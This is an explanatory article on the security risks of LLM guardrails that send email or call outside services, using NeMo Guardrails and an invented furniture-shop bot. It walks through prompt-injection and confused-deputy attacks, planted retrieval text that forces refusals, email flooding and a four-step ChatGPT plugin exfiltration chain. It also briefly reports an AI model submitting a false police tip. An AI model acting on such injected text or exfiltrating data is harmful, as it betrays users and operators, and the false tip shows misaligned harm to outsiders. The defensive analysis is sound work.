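# Security risks of guardrails that can send email, trigger automations and call other outside tools

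## What guardrails are and how they come to run actions

A guardrail is software that checks the text passing in either direction between a large language model and its users. A company with a chatbot on its website might use guardrails to reject abusive messages, stop the bot from discussing politics, or mask card numbers before the model reads them. Developers often shorten the word to "rail".

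Developers of language models train some restraint into them, which a company running a chatbot cannot easily change. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, call this restraint embedded rails. They contrast it with programmable rails, which a developer writes for one application and which work with any model the application uses. They advise against relying on programmable rails alone, especially for safety.

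A programmable rail usually passes a message, blocks it or changes it. Some guardrail frameworks also let a rail call an action, which is a function, usually in Python, that the framework runs. An action can be as simple as checking a message for forbidden words, but it can also send an email, start an automation, post to a chat channel or query a service on the internet. Those outside calls bring security risks that passing, blocking or changing a message does not.

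NeMo Guardrails, the toolkit that Rebedea and colleagues introduced, is useful for studying those risks because it handles both kinds of action. It is open source and comes from NVIDIA, the chip company, which lists connecting a model to other services among the toolkit's main benefits, alongside safety. Outside connections were part of the design from the start. The 2023 paper defines an action as custom code that the bot can invoke, "usually for connecting to a third-party API" (an interface through which one program calls another). Its first worked example sends questions about mathematics and distances to Wolfram Alpha, an online calculation service.

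Developers can load the toolkit as a library inside their own application or run it as a service, the guardrails server. According to NVIDIA's *Run the Guardrails Server*, the server loads its configurations from a local directory when it starts. It then accepts chat requests, applies the rails and calls the model. Its interface resembles those of the commercial model providers, so adding guardrails to an existing application may only require changing the web address the application calls.

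A separate program, the actions server, can run the actions. The guardrails server sends it an action's name and parameters, and the actions server returns a status and a result. The actions server is optional, but NVIDIA's *Use the Actions Server* highly recommends it for production. Without it, actions run in the guardrails server's own process.

### The five types of rail

NVIDIA sorts rails by the point at which they apply:

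- Input rails check the user's message before the model reads it, and can reject or rewrite it.
- Retrieval rails check passages that the system has fetched from a document store to help the model answer, and can drop or edit them.
- Dialog rails steer the conversation, and determine whether the bot runs an action, gives a scripted reply or has the model write one.
- Execution rails check what goes into an action and what comes out of it.
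- Output rails check the model's reply before the user sees it, and can block or alter it.

The meaning of "execution rail" has changed. Rebedea and colleagues used the term for any rail that calls a custom action, including moderation and fact-checking. In current documentation, such as NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, execution rails are the controls placed around actions and tools.

### One message, step by step

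NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* shows how the system handles a single question. Developers write rails in Colang, a small, Python-like language, and a sequence of steps written in it is called a flow. In the guide's example, a bot answers questions about the US jobs report, and a user asks it how many people were unemployed in March.

If the developer has set up input rails, these run on the message first. A common one is the self-check, in which the framework puts the message and the company's policy into a prompt and has a model answer whether the message should be blocked. If the answer is "yes", the bot refuses and processing stops.

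Next, the framework uses the model to label what the user wants. It searches the developer's example phrases for the five closest to the message and includes them in a prompt. The model then generates a short label, here "ask about headline numbers". NVIDIA calls such a label a canonical form.

Once it has the label, the runtime (the part of the framework that processes events) looks for the next step, in which the bot either says something or runs an action. For an action, the runtime starts the function, waits for the result, and then looks for the next step again. A flow can therefore run one action, speak, and run another. Processing stops when no steps remain.

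In the jobs example, the next step is to answer, so a retrieval action fetches relevant passages from the report and the model writes a reply that gives a figure of 8.4 million. If the developer has configured an output rail, it then runs a self-check on the reply, much like the one at the start. Even a trivial message can set off most of this sequence. NVIDIA's *Generation Options* shows a "hello" to a test bot activating an input check, the labelling step, the choice of next step, the writing of the reply and an output check.

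Most of these steps are actions. The self-checks, the labelling, the choice of next step and the retrieval are all functions that a flow starts with the keyword `execute`. The sample flows in NVIDIA's *Built-in Actions Reference* start a web search with the same keyword, and a function that sends an email would start the same way. A developer who can add a moderation check therefore already knows most of what is needed to add an action that reaches outside systems.

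According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, since release 0.24.0 the action behind a rail can return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform a message. The action is still an ordinary Python function, and it can contact other systems before it returns that decision.

### Two ways an action starts

An action runs when the next step in the conversation is an instruction to execute it by name. Either a developer or the model can supply that instruction.

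A developer specifies the action by writing a flow. In the Wolfram Alpha example, the flow covers mathematical questions and contains a line that executes the Wolfram Alpha request. Anyone reviewing the configuration can see from that line which action will run. The model still has some influence, because it generates the label that determines whether the flow applies to a message. Input rails, by contrast, run on every message, whatever its label.

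The model supplies the instruction when no flow covers the situation. The runtime retrieves the five most relevant flows, puts them in a prompt, and has the model predict what should come next. The prediction may be something for the bot to say or an action to run, and NVIDIA lists "execute some_action" as a possible output.

Rebedea and colleagues wanted this behaviour because it lets a bot handle requests its developer did not foresee. In their example, a travel bot has a flow for booking bus tickets. When a user asks for a flight, the model should generate a similar flow for flights. If the bus flow contains an `execute` line, the flight flow may well contain one too.

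The toolkit puts some limits on this route. The built-in flow that consults the model has a priority of 0.9, against a default of 1, so a developer's flow takes precedence whenever it has a next step. According to NVIDIA's code reference, the function behind the built-in flow also generates a next step only after a user intent, meaning a freshly labelled user message. In Colang 2.0, which is available but not the default, developers can hand over control more deliberately by putting three dots in a flow where the model should generate the continuation, as NVIDIA's *LLM Flows* demonstrates.

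A reviewer can read the developer's flows before launch and list every action in them, but can't do the same for next steps that a model generates during the conversation. Those steps depend partly on what the user typed, which leaves them open to prompt injection (text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions).

### How tool calling differs

Applications can also connect a model to outside services without any guardrail action, through tool calling. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* sets out the usual loop:

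1. The application sends the conversation to the model along with a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a request to use one of them, for example `get_weather` with the city set to Paris.
3. The application runs the function.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, with an identifier that ties it to the request.
5. The model writes its final answer, or requests another tool and the loop repeats.

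The model never calls the weather service directly. It can only produce a request, and the application's code determines what happens to that request. The tool-calling documentation for Spring, a widely used Java framework, describes this separation as a critical security consideration.

NeMo Guardrails also supports leaving the application to run the tools. In the sample code in NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library*, the model's reply comes back through the guardrails with its tool requests attached, and a loop in the application runs each tool. An experimental engine called IORails can check the requests and results, but it does not run the tools either.

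With a guardrail action, the framework itself calls the outside service. The component that enforces rules on the model also runs the code that contacts the mail or chat service, and that code needs a credential (a key, password or token) for the service. An email sent by a guardrail action may look identical to the recipient to one sent through tool calling, but a different program sends it, so an attacker would have to influence or break into a different program.

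### Ready-made connections to outside services

The toolkit includes ten ready-made actions for outside services. Each is a wrapper, a thin layer of code around a connector from LangChain, an open-source framework for linking models to other software. Five query search engines: `bing_search`, `google_search`, `searx_search`, `google_serper` and `serp_api_query`. Three look up information from a particular source: `wikipedia_query`, `wolframalpha_query` and `openweather_query`, which is for weather. The other two are `apify`, for web scraping and automation, and `zapier_nla_query`, for automations through Zapier. All but the Wikipedia and Searx wrappers need an API key.

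These wrappers are off by default and load only when the operator has set the environment variable `NEMO_GUARDRAILS_DEMO_ACTIONS` (an environment variable is a setting that a program reads from its surroundings when it starts). The name suggests that NVIDIA means them for demonstrations. However, NVIDIA's instructions for the actions server say that it registers all predefined actions at startup, and their sample listing shows all ten wrappers without mentioning the variable. An operator can check what a given server will run by requesting its list of actions, which is available at a fixed address.

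As of release 0.22.0, a standard installation no longer includes LangChain, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version. An operator who wants the wrappers must also install LangChain.

Unlike the search and lookup tools, the Zapier wrapper is used mainly to change things in other applications. Zapier is an automation service that links thousands of applications, and a single account can send Slack messages, add rows to a spreadsheet and draft emails in Gmail. The wrapper uses Zapier's Natural Language Actions (NLA) API, which took instructions in ordinary English. Zapier renamed it AI Actions on 6 November 2023, according to the changelog in Zapier's *AI Actions Beta*. A Zapier notice set 17 November 2023 as the end of public deployments, in which an application acted on its end users' own Zapier accounts, and moved private deployments with an API key to AI Actions. AI Actions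 is now deprecated, and Zapier's *AI Actions* directs developers to Zapier MCP, which offers the company's automations through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

NeMo's Zapier wrapper still follows the old design. NVIDIA's code reference shows that it extends LangChain's Zapier class, and LangChain's documentation lists the old NLA address as that class's default. LangChain has deprecated the equivalent class in its JavaScript version, saying that Zapier has "sunsetted" the API. It is unclear whether the old address still responds to any requests. A developer who wants Zapier automations today would do better to write a new action than to switch on the bundled one.

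### How developers add email and chat

None of the ten wrappers is a dedicated email or team-chat tool. Developers normally add those themselves, and NVIDIA's *Configuring Custom Actions* gives external APIs as one reason to do so.

NVIDIA's *Custom Actions* shows how to add an action to a guardrail, using a filter for confidential terms as an example. The developer writes a Python function in a file named `actions.py` and marks it with the tag `@action`. A flow then calls the function by name, and a line in the configuration file turns the flow on as a rail. The filter function returns true or false, but the same page also sketches an action that fetches user data from an external service. That action goes in the same file and uses the same tag.

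A developer can also register an existing LangChain component under a name, and flows can then execute it like any other action. The sample in NVIDIA's *Use a Runnable as an Action in Guardrails* only searches a message for a keyword, but NVIDIA notes that a registered component can call third-party APIs too.

A flow can pass specific values to an action as parameters, and the action's function can also read the context of the conversation. In the 2023 version, that context held the whole event history, including user messages, bot messages and earlier actions. An author can therefore write an action that emails someone much more of the conversation than the message that triggered it.

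### A running example

Take an invented case: a furniture shop with a customer-support bot on its website. The shop wants a person to see serious complaints quickly, so its developer writes this flow and switches it on as an input rail:

```text
define flow escalate serious complaint
  $serious = execute check_complaint(text=$user_message)
  if $serious
    execute email_supervisor(text=$user_message)
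    execute post_to_team_chat(text=$user_message)
```

The flow runs on every message a customer sends. `check_complaint` uses a language model to check whether the message describes an injury, a legal threat or anything else a supervisor should see at once. If it does, `email_supervisor` logs in to the shop's mail service and emails the supervisor. `post_to_team_chat` then uses the shop's API key to call an automation service like Zapier, which posts an alert in the staff chat. The flow does not stop the conversation, so the bot then answers the customer as usual.

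In this example, the developer's flow names both actions. If the developer also used `email_supervisor` in the bot's dialog flows, the model could be given those flows as examples when it generates a next step. It might then name the action on its own in a situation nobody had planned for.

`check_complaint` is an internal check, since its only effect is a verdict inside the shop's own application. The other two are outward actions, which send data to systems outside the application. Both include the customer's text exactly as typed.

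## Why an outward action carries more risk than an internal check

In the furniture shop's flow, the lines that run `check_complaint` and `email_supervisor` look much alike. If `check_complaint` runs when it shouldn't, the shop wastes a little computing time, but if `email_supervisor` does, it sends a customer's words to somebody's inbox.

Definitions of guardrails tend not to distinguish outward actions from internal checks. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and "determines if and how some enforcement actions can be taken" to reduce the risks in them. Its examples are stopping an input and changing an output to make it harmless, which both happen inside the application, but an email to a supervisor would also fit the definition. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations*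 does treat outside connections as a separate danger. It warns that attackers may be able to manipulate the resources a model can reach, which can bring "a dramatic increase in the risk" of deploying it.

### Five questions to ask about an action

How far an action reaches outside the application is a matter of degree. Five questions help to place it:

1. Does data leave the application? Once another company holds a copy, the operator can't be sure of getting it back.
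2. Does the action use a credential? Code that holds a key can do whatever the key permits, which may be much more than the action needs.
3. Does anything outside the application change? A sent email and a new spreadsheet row are changes. A lookup usually isn't.
4. Can the operator undo the change? Deleting a spreadsheet row is easy, but nobody can make a recipient unread an email.
5. Does content from outside come back? A web page may contain text that an attacker wrote, and the model may read it next.

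For a filter that searches a message for forbidden words, the answer to every question that applies is "no". For `post_to_team_chat`, the answer to the first three is "yes". Staff can delete the message it posts, but someone may read it first.

The answers don't add up to a score. One change that nobody can reverse may matter more than everything else on the list.

### Hard cases

Many common actions fall somewhere between the word filter and the chat post.

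| Action | Does data leave? | Credential? | Outside change? | Can the operator undo it? | Does outside content return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check on a hosted model | Yes, to the model's provider | Yes | None, apart from logs | Can't recall the text | Only a verdict |
| Third-party moderation service | Yes, to one more company | Usually | None, apart from logs | Can't recall the text | Only a score or label |
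| Read-only web search | Yes, the query | Usually | None, apart from logs | Can't recall the query | Yes, text by strangers |
| Alert to the operator's own security team | Yes, if another company hosts the mail or chat | Yes | A message arrives | Partly | Little or none |
| Email draft that nobody sends | Yes, if another company hosts the mailbox | Yes | A draft appears | Yes, mostly | Little or none |

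A self-check on a hosted model sends the customer's message to the company that runs the model, so it isn't strictly internal. The bot would normally send the same message to a model anyway to get a reply. If both calls go to the same provider, the self-check reveals very little new. The exception is a message that the check blocks, because the provider has then received text that the operator decided not to process. An operator can avoid this by running the checking model on its own machines.

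A third-party moderation service resembles an outward action in its privacy risk, because it shares the conversation with a company that would otherwise never have seen it. Its mistakes are like those of an internal check, since a wrong score usually causes nothing more than a wrong refusal.

A web search changes nothing, but the query can reveal private information. One of NVIDIA's sample flows passes the user's query straight to Google. If a customer asks whether the foam in a sofa could have caused her son's asthma, Google receives a question about a child's health. The search also returns pages written by strangers, so outside content matters more here than in any other case in the table.

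An alert to the operator's own security team creates another copy of sensitive text that somebody has to protect, even though the people who read it already work for the operator. Gaggle, a company whose software monitors what pupils write on school accounts, saved screenshots of the activity that triggered each alert. As New West Record reported, anyone with the link could open the screenshots without a password, and school officials in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave such links to journalists. In some of the documents, students had written about suicide attempts.

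An unsent draft email is easier to correct than a sent one, because a person can delete it before any recipient sees it. The main risk is a key that can send drafts as well as create them, because an attacker who gets control of it can send emails too. For tasks such as scheduling an appointment, NVIDIA suggests giving the user a link to a pre-filled form, which the user can edit before submitting. The integration then doesn't need permission to make the booking.

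### Checks make errors

Outward actions call for more caution partly because every check is sometimes wrong. A check can miss a harmful message or raise a false alarm by reacting to a harmless one.

Recent measurements of false alarms vary widely. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false alarm rates on a set of harmless prompts of 0.1% for Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 1.6% for the paper's own system. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a version of Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%), while two other detectors rejected one and three. The two papers used different prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

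Harmless messages that look suspicious cause more false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a test on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. The false-alarm rate of one guardrail, Granite, rose from 1.77% for prompts with one such word to 10.62% for prompts with three. The paper's own guardrail raised no false alarms on the same prompts, so the problem isn't inevitable. But *PIDS-Bench* (2026) points out that NotInject may understate the problem for realistic messages, because its creators planted the trigger words.

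Harmless retrieved documents can also set off a detector. The full set of defences in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate retrievals, or about 1 in 18. Most of these false alarms involved text that reads like instructions, such as technical documentation. A furniture shop whose bot retrieves passages from assembly manuals could see similar false alarms.

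The highest error rates come from guardrails that judge each step of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested two current models in this role on 200 recorded runs, covering two kinds of attack. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% of the successful attacks of one kind and 12% of the other, but it also blocked 42% and 40% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of those runs, 26% and 14%, but missed more of the successful attacks, 36% and 44%. These rates are for whole runs, where the guardrail can make a mistake at any of many steps, so they would overstate the error rate on a single chat message.

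NVIDIA warns that its safety rails occasionally block safe requests, and that this happens more often when a developer combines several rails. If five rails each have a 0.5% false-alarm rate and err independently, the chance that at least one reacts to a harmless message is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. NVIDIA also says that the labelling step may generalise wrongly, so that rails "trigger unexpectedly". In a dialog flow that sends email, a wrong label could be enough to send one.

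### Where the errors land

When an internal check raises a false alarm, the customer usually gets a refusal, which they see immediately. They can then rephrase the question or phone the shop. If enough people complain, the operator can adjust the check so that later customers get an answer.

A false alarm is harder to notice and correct when it triggers an outward action. If a guardrail sends a customer's message to the shop's supervisor by mistake, the mail, automation and chat services each receive a copy. The customer could best spot the error but sees only a normal reply and doesn't know the message was sent on.

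Recipients may also act on a false alarm before anyone corrects it. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing people in an online chat with classmates. The joke triggered Gaggle's monitoring software, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, they interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school system hadn't used the product as intended, which was to let schools intervene before a problem reached the police. State law also required schools to report any threat of mass violence. The software was therefore not the only cause of the arrest, but its alert started the process, and a later correction could not undo what followed.

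Gaggle checks text and alerts people, as some guardrails do, though it isn't a guardrail around a language model. Lurye reports that it flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms from homework. School officials also credit the technology with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

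According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip through a police website about unsolved murders, and a spam filter caught it before it reached detectives. Claude wasn't acting as a guardrail, but the case shows that containing an outward error can depend on the recipient's defences.

### The same error rate at a different price

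The argument fits in a short formula. Let N be the number of harmless messages a day, f the false-alarm rate and c the average cost of one false alarm. The expected daily cost is then:

```text
daily cost of false alarms = N × f × c
```

Letting a guardrail send email doesn't change how many messages it checks or how often it makes mistakes. It increases the harm from each mistake, by an amount that depends on who receives the email and what they do with it.

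In a hypothetical example, the furniture shop has grown into a large chain whose bot receives 100,000 harmless messages a day, and its check has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If the rail refuses messages, 500 customers a day get a wrong refusal. If it sends email, the supervisor gets 500 wrong emails a day, and the shop's flow adds 500 wrong posts in the staff chat. At the false-alarm rates in *GuardrailAgent*, the daily number of false alarms would range from 100 with Llama Guard 4 to 2,200 with OpenAI's moderation service, assuming customers' messages resembled the test prompts.

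Suppose another 20 messages a day describe a real injury or legal threat, and the check catches all of them. The supervisor then receives 520 emails a day, of which 1 in 26 matters. At one minute each, reading them takes more than eight and a half hours. A check that is right about 99.5% of harmless messages can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmless messages are so much more common than emergencies.

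In this example, the false alarms go to the shop's own supervisor, who can delete them. If the developer sent the alerts to an insurer or the police instead, the check would be just as accurate, but each mistake would do far more harm.

### Missed messages and alerts nobody sends

False alarms matter even though a missed block can do much greater harm. A bot that gives dangerous advice about a gas heater may hurt someone, while an unnecessary email only wastes time. But Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) note in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that blocking legitimate requests could cause economic losses or harm public health where people rely on the system for finance or healthcare.

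Adding an email to a rail doesn't help the check catch more, because `check_complaint` returns the same verdict whatever the next line of the flow does with it. But the email does make it riskier to increase the check's sensitivity. The figures in *SkillHarm* suggest that catching more attacks tends to mean blocking more normal work. An operator may accept many extra refusals to catch one more attack, but be much less willing to accept the same number of extra emails to outsiders. So it makes sense to use a lower threshold for blocking a message than for emailing someone about it.

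The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a refusal sometimes isn't enough, and a rail that can't alert anyone leaves people in danger. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers then considered whether to refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company banned the account but didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" its referral threshold required. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reports that five of them were children at a local secondary school. OpenAI later found a second account, so the ban hadn't kept the killer off ChatGPT.

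Nobody can know whether a police referral would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under the new ones. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the company's earlier referrals at roughly 15 to 30 a year. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI now claims more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than six years' worth at the old rate. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is impossible to tell how many were justified. Mint reports that OpenAI had earlier worried about unannounced police visits distressing young people and their families.

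The harm that silence can cause is a good reason to give some systems outward actions, but a weaker reason to let a model's verdict trigger them without human review. OpenAI had people review the flagged account before deciding whether to involve the police. In the furniture shop, the supervisor similarly reads the complaint and decides whether anyone outside the company needs to hear about it. A flow that emailed an insurer or a regulator directly would remove that step.

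### Triggering a rail on purpose

So far the false alarms have been accidents. An attacker can also set off a rail deliberately.

Zhang and colleagues studied how to make safeguards reject harmless requests. They started with prompts that a safeguard already treated as unsafe, then used an automated search to shorten and disguise them while checking that they still caused rejections. With access to the safeguard's internal parameters, the search found strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 reject over 97% of harmless requests. Without that access, the highest rejection rate on the same model was about 87%, and on GPT-4o it stayed below 16%. The two defences they tried reduced the attack's success but also cut the detection of unsafe content to below 30% and pushed ordinary false alarms above 10%.

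In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) had a similar aim and hid their text in the documents that a bot searches for answers. When a user's question retrieved a planted passage, the model treated it as a dangerous request and refused to answer. They tested eight models on three collections of questions, and the planted texts made up at most about 0.11% of each document store. When the attack used no knowledge of the search system, GPT-4 refused 79% of the targeted questions in one collection and about 25% in each of the others. The refusals came from the models' own safety training, so these figures don't measure how a separate guardrail would respond.

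In both studies, the attacker had to get text into other people's requests, for instance by tampering with a prompt template or editing a web page that the bot uses, because a refusal mainly affects the person who receives it. Someone who triggers an internal check with their own messages gets little more than refusals.

An internal check can also fail in a way that hurts many users at once, because some text can make a model-based guardrail run for far longer than usual. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that made guardrails generate 13 to 63 times as much text before reaching a verdict, and in one test the delay grew to 148 times its normal length. A single planted document could slow down other agents that shared the guardrail. However, the harm is mostly delay and computing cost, and it doesn't leave thousands of messages with people outside the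 system.

An attacker can trigger an outward action just by sending messages. In the furniture shop, anyone can open the chat window and falsely claim that a bookcase has fallen on a child. `check_complaint` flags the message and emails the supervisor. Even a check with a false-alarm rate of zero would send the email, because the message does describe an injury.

A script can then repeat the message with small changes. At one message a second, again an invented figure, the attacker produces 3,600 emails and 3,600 chat posts an hour, and matches a whole day's 500 accidental emails in less than nine minutes. A real injury report that arrives during this will be hard to find. The mail provider may also limit or suspend the shop's account, which could stop its order confirmations as well. If the framework retries sends that seem to have failed, it may also send duplicates.

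Attackers have done much the same to ordinary customer-service software. Zendesk, a widely used help-desk platform, can automatically send a confirmation email when someone submits a support request. Many of its corporate customers let anyone submit a request without checking the email address entered. In October 2025, attackers used this to send the security journalist Brian Krebs thousands of emails within a few hours, from the addresses of companies such as Discord, NordVPN and The Washington Post (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The attackers chose both the recipient and the subject line, which is more control than the shop's flow gives a customer.

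Zendesk already limited how quickly people could create requests, but the limits didn't prevent the flood, which the company described as a "distributed, many-against-one" attack. Hundreds of its customers' accounts each sent some of the emails, so no single account had to send very many. A limit on each visitor to the furniture shop's chat would have the same weakness if the attacker used a hundred connections. A cap on total emails to the supervisor would limit the flood, but once the attacker had used it up, a genuine alert might not get through.

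The problem has also been hard to stop. Zendesk advised its customers to accept requests only from users they had added, and to remove certain placeholders, which are fields that fill in automatically, from their automatic replies. A new wave followed in January 2026, and some people complained of receiving more than 1,000 emails, according to Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026). Zendesk said it had added new safety features, but TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users* found that the spam continued. Many of the companies involved want strangers to be able to contact them, and the furniture shop can't reasonably require customers to prove who they are before they report an injury.

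Planted text could make such a flood last longer. If the shop attached an alert to a retrieval rail, one planted passage in its document store could trigger an email each time a customer's question retrieved it. The attacker would need to plant the passage only once, because ordinary customers would then set off the alerts.

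## How untrusted text can steer an action

Text from outside can influence which action runs, when it runs, what it sends and who receives it. An attacker who floods the supervisor's inbox controls only when the shop's emails go out.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and nothing reliably stops it from treating a document as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives a simple example in which someone emails a user's AI assistant and tells it to forward all the user's email to a third party.

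Researchers often call an injection direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in an email, web page or document that the model reads. The furniture shop's bot is open to direct injection through its chat window and indirect injection through its document store.

How much harm an injection does depends on what the model's software can access. The guardrails server has the password to the shop's mail account, and a customer without the password may be able to get the server to use it. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them.

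The problem is older than language models. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, illustrates it with a web browser in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. A user opens a malicious page, and the page makes the browser send a command that changes the firewall settings on the user's home router, which the attacker could not have reached directly.

Current models resist the best-known injections fairly well. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested an agent running GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, team chat, cloud storage, banking and travel booking. Only 0.2% of 935 standard injections succeeded, even without added defences. This result may overstate the model's resistance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, suspect that developers have trained newer models on widely used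 attack templates.

Choi and colleagues also tried 108 attacks that contained no instructions. The planted text imitated data that the agent had reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender, so that the agent would carry on with the user's task but act on false information. Nearly half (49.1%) succeeded. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens incoming text for injections, detected none of the attacks. AlignmentCheck, a guardrail that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of them. An operator therefore can't count on a guardrail to catch harmful text before the agent acts on it.

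### NVIDIA's browser rule

NVIDIA begins its security guidelines with a "golden rule": treat the model as "a web browser under the complete control of the user" and everything it generates as untrusted. Companies with websites already treat browsers this way, because a visitor can send a web server any request, whatever buttons the page displays. The server therefore has to check each request itself, and NVIDIA asks developers to check a model's output in the same way.

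The rule also requires any service the model calls to run in the user's context. If a user has no right to see a database record, the model should not be able to fetch it for them. This would stop a user from exploiting a confused deputy, because the deputy would have no more authority than the user.

NVIDIA's guidelines divide the work between three components. The model produces text, a dispatch engine searches that text for requests to use an outside resource, and a separate internal API handles each resource. The internal API confirms that the user may make the request, checks the parameters and holds the key, which the model never sees. Wherever possible, the API's developer writes the outside web address into the code, so the model can't supply a different one.

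The second half of the rule doesn't fit the furniture shop well. An anonymous customer has no account with the shop's mail service, so `email_supervisor` has to use the shop's own. For such cases, NVIDIA also suggests that developers ask, "Would I deliberately expose this resource with this interface directly to the internet?" Many businesses would let strangers send a short message to one member of staff through an ordinary contact form, but none would offer a form that sends any text to any address from the company's own account. The more of the email a customer's text can control, the more `email_supervisor` resembles the second form.

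The rule also assumes that the user is the attacker. If text on a stranger's web page takes over the model, running it in the user's context offers little protection, because the model can still reach everything the user can.

### What each kind of control gives an attacker

In the shop's flow, a customer can trigger the alert just by describing an injury. They could also try to word their message so that `check_complaint` returns "no", since it uses a language model. They would gain little, because this would only hide their own complaint.

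The customer also controls the body of the email without needing an injection, because the flow copies their message exactly as typed. A false injury report could include a notice, supposedly from the shop's IT department, asking the supervisor to sign in on a fake page. The email would come from the shop's own alert system, which the supervisor has learned to take seriously. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers with a similar goal, who want an email assistant to send a colleague a message asking them to approve something sensitive or ignore an alert.

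If the supervisor uses an AI assistant to summarise their inbox, the customer's text also becomes an indirect injection against that assistant. Because the email comes from an internal address, the assistant or its filters may be less likely to flag it.

The shop's flow fixes the recipient, so an attacker who controls only the body of the email can deceive only the people the shop has chosen to email. Suppose the developer adds a recipient parameter to `email_supervisor` so that the bot can also send customers a transcript of their chat. The model may now supply the address after reading the customer's text. An attacker could then use the shop to send unwanted email to anyone, much as attackers used Zendesk. If the email includes retrieved documents or other parts of the conversation that the customer never sees, the attacker could also have that information sent to themselves. Limits on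 recipients are important because they help prevent such leaks.

Attackers have the most power when they can influence which action runs. NeMo Guardrails may leave that choice to the model when no flow covers the situation, and an attacker who influences it could start any action that the framework lets the model name. They could also combine actions, for example by looking up a customer's order with one and posting the details publicly with another. Each new action adds to the possible combinations, even if it seems harmless when the developer reviews it alone.

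Tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks suggest that attacks succeed more often when the user's request leaves more of the action open. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the action open, 23.2% for requests in between, and 13.9% when the request specified the action fully. The groups contained few tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the other sets of tasks generally followed the same order.

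### Why a check on the reply comes too late

Text can also reach the model in the result of a tool call. According to NVIDIA, NeMo Guardrails doesn't apply input rails to these results and trusts them by default. NVIDIA demonstrates the gap with a short program in which a user asks for NVIDIA's stock price for a client, John Smith. One tool returns a price of $180. Another looks up the client's ID and, for the test, returns "BOMB ME". The model has instructions to always respond using the client ID.

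NVIDIA gives the typical reply under three configurations:

- With no rails, the bot replies "Client ID BOMB ME — NVIDIA (NVDA) stock price: $180.00."
- With input rails only, it gives the same reply.
- With input and output rails, it replies "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that."

NVIDIA presents these as expected results that may vary slightly, so they illustrate the gap but don't measure how often it matters. An offensive client ID is a fairly mild problem, but a tool result could also contain a prompt injection, and the input rails wouldn't check that either.

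NVIDIA strongly recommends adding output rails. This solves the problem in the demonstration because the rail blocks the reply before the user sees it. But the application in NVIDIA's program runs the tools before the model writes the reply. If one of the tools had sent an email, the email would already have gone by the time the user saw a refusal.

The furniture shop's flow is an input rail, so it emails the alert to the supervisor even earlier, before the bot starts writing a reply.

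The output rail in the demonstration is also poorly suited to email, because its prompt covers only explicit, abusive or otherwise offensive content. A polite email containing a customer's home address would pass, whoever the recipient was. To protect an outward action, a check has to run before the action and examine its parameters.

### The ChatGPT plugin demonstration

In 2023, ChatGPT users could install plugins that connected it to other companies' services. In May of that year, Rehberger demonstrated that a web page could make ChatGPT use two of these plugins to take a summary of someone's email. WebPilot fetched web pages, and Zapier's plugin could read the user's email once the user had granted it access.

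The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker put instructions for the model on a web page.
2. The victim asked ChatGPT to visit the page, and WebPilot fetched it.
3. ChatGPT followed the instructions, used Zapier's plugin to retrieve the victim's latest email, and wrote a short summary of it.
4. ChatGPT added the summary to a web address that the attacker controlled and had WebPilot open it, which delivered the summary to the attacker.

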